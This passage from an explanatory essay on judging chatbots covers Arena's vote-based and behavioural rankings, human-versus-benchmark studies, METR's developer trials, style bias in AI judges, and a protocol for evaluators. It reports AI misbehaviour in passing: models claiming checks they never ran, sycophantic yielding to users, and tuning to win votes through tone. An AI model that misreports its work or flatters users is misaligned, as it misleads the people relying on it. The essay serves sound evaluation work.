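Arena has also begun to measure what happens after an answer. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on signals such as whether users download the files a model produces, express disapproval or ask it to try again. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they carried out tasks for users. The index counts failures such as claiming to have run checks that the model never ran. A voter who reads only the final message would probably count such a claim in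 the model's favour.

Behavioural measures can be flawed too. Until September, Arena's "steerability" score credited models for fixing a mistake after the user complained, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena now also credits models for getting things right the first time.

Arena sells evaluations to companies, including the developers it ranks, so it has a commercial interest in those developers' continued participation. *短短10个月几乎翻倍* ("Nearly doubled in just ten months"), a report by IT之家 (2026), puts Arena's valuation at $3.1 billion in October 2026. This commercial interest doesn't make the ratings wrong, but it makes it more important that outsiders can check them, which Arena allows by publishing code and some of its votes.

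### The case for trusting impressions

People's impressions of a model often agree with its benchmark scores. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) had 2,104 paid annotators compare four Llama 2 chat models with GPT-3.5 in more than 13,000 conversations. The team then tested the Llama models on 160 benchmarks. Scores on most of them, including tests of factual knowledge, reading and common sense, rose and fell with the human ratings. A formula fitted to three of the models also predicted the human ratings of the fourth fairly well.

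This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The models differed mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate. They also came from one developer and had the same kind of training, which probably gave them similar conversational styles. The study therefore shows that people can tell a much more capable model from a less capable one when style hardly varies, but not that they would correctly rank two equally large models from different companies.

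There were exceptions. Ratings for conversations in which people tried to provoke dishonest or harmful answers tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for open questions and for help with language were unrelated to most benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to provoke into bad behaviour, or that the safety benchmarks were poor.

A better argument for impressions is that only users can judge some qualities. If a reader can't follow an explanation, it was unclear to that reader, whatever the model scores on a benchmark. Users also judge whether a reply addressed what they meant and whether its tone was bearable after a bad day. Benchmarks with fixed answers don't measure these qualities, which matter for most of what people use chatbots for.

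Conversation is also good for finding problems that nobody has written a test for. With the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, the only warning came from testers who had used the model, though they could not name the fault or estimate how common it was.

### Where impressions should fail

Votes should track competence best when the models differ greatly and the voters can check the answers. If ratings span 400 points, a 70-point advantage from style moves a model up a few places. The top 29 models of November 2026 spanned 45 points, so the same advantage could move a model from last to first among them. The leading models are also the ones buyers most want to compare.

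The difficulty of a question also affects what votes measure. On easy questions both models are usually right, so voters reasonably choose based on presentation. On hard questions the models differ more in accuracy, but fewer voters can tell. Votes are most informative on moderately difficult questions, where models still make mistakes and ordinary people still notice them. As models improve, fewer questions fall in that range. A separate ranking for expert prompts helps only if the people who write those prompts can also judge the answers.

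Confident errors distort ratings more than random noise does, because an assertive tone hides mistakes and so shifts votes toward the wrong answer. More votes make the rating more precise but don't correct this bias. Once developers tune models to win votes, an earlier correlation between votes and competence is not reliable evidence about the new models. LMArena itself wrote that developers learn from its users which phrasing sounds more helpful and what tone feels more human.

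### Feeling faster

People might judge a model better when they use it for their own work, since they see the results. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of about five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

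The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Perhaps the work felt easier, so they assumed it was faster.

The slowdown itself is out of date. METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because 30% to 50% of developers had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI presumably helped most with those tasks, so the true benefit was probably larger.

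Even so, these experts were working on code they knew well, and they were wrong about whether the model sped them up or slowed them down. A satisfied user's estimate of the time a model saves is therefore poor evidence, whatever the real figure is.

### Whether AI judges do better

Replacing human voters with a language model makes evaluation cheaper, but the model often has the same weakness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and AI judges evaluate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

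Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's results and Arena's human rankings. That is excellent for predicting votes, but a judge that reproduces the voters' ranking so closely probably shares much of their taste for style.

AI judges are more useful when they have evidence and a narrow question. The fact-checker in the Google DeepMind experiment searched the web and judged one sentence at a time, and it was more accurate than the human majority. Charm has much less influence on a model that is asked "is this sentence supported by this source?" than on one that is asked which of two answers is better.

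### A protocol for evaluators

Someone choosing a model for a school, a clinic or a company can learn much more from the same amount of conversation by organizing it differently.

1. **Use questions with known answers or outcomes.** For models that are right 90% and 80% of the time, 100 questions scored against an answer key are typically just enough to separate them from chance. If voters spot only 20% of errors, the same comparison takes nearly 10,000 votes. For open-ended work, record an outcome, such as the time a task took, since METR's developers misjudged exactly that. Write new questions, because developers may have trained on ones that circulate publicly.

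2. **Score correctness before reading for tone.** Crowdworkers in the assertiveness study could not keep their general impression out of their ratings for factual accuracy. One person can copy out the claims as a plain list for someone else to check, and only then should anyone rate the full answer.

3. **Plant a false belief.** Ask each question neutrally, then with a wrong suggestion from the user, then with a right one. The wrong suggestion tests for sycophancy. The right one is needed because training against sycophancy made some small models reject good evidence, and a model that contradicts everybody would otherwise look honest.

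4. **Continue for several turns.** Nearly all the failures in the FIGS tests came after the first reply. The person playing the user should repeat the claim, mention personal experience and express disappointment. In some conversations they should also produce valid new evidence, to see whether the model changes its mind when it ought to.

5. **Give the checkers time and tools.** Hurried readers approved most of the wrong answers from the reading model trained on approval. Web search helps, and an AI fact-checker can help further if it shows its quotations and search results. Hide its verdict, which raters tend to follow too readily.

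6. **Have someone else judge the answers.** People who write a prompt may share its mistaken premise or want the model to take their side. It is still a conjecture that this makes them more biased than independent raters, so collect both sets of ratings if possible. The prompt's author remains the best judge of whether the answer was clear and met the need.

7. **Report warmth and accuracy separately.** In the FIGS tests, the instruction that made models yield less also made them colder, which a single score would have hidden. Suppose one model gets 92% of answers right and scores 3.6 out of 5 for warmth, while another gets 84% right and scores 4.5. A combined score could put either first, depending on the weights. A clinic checking drug doses and a helpline for lonely people should probably choose differently, and they need both numbers to do so.
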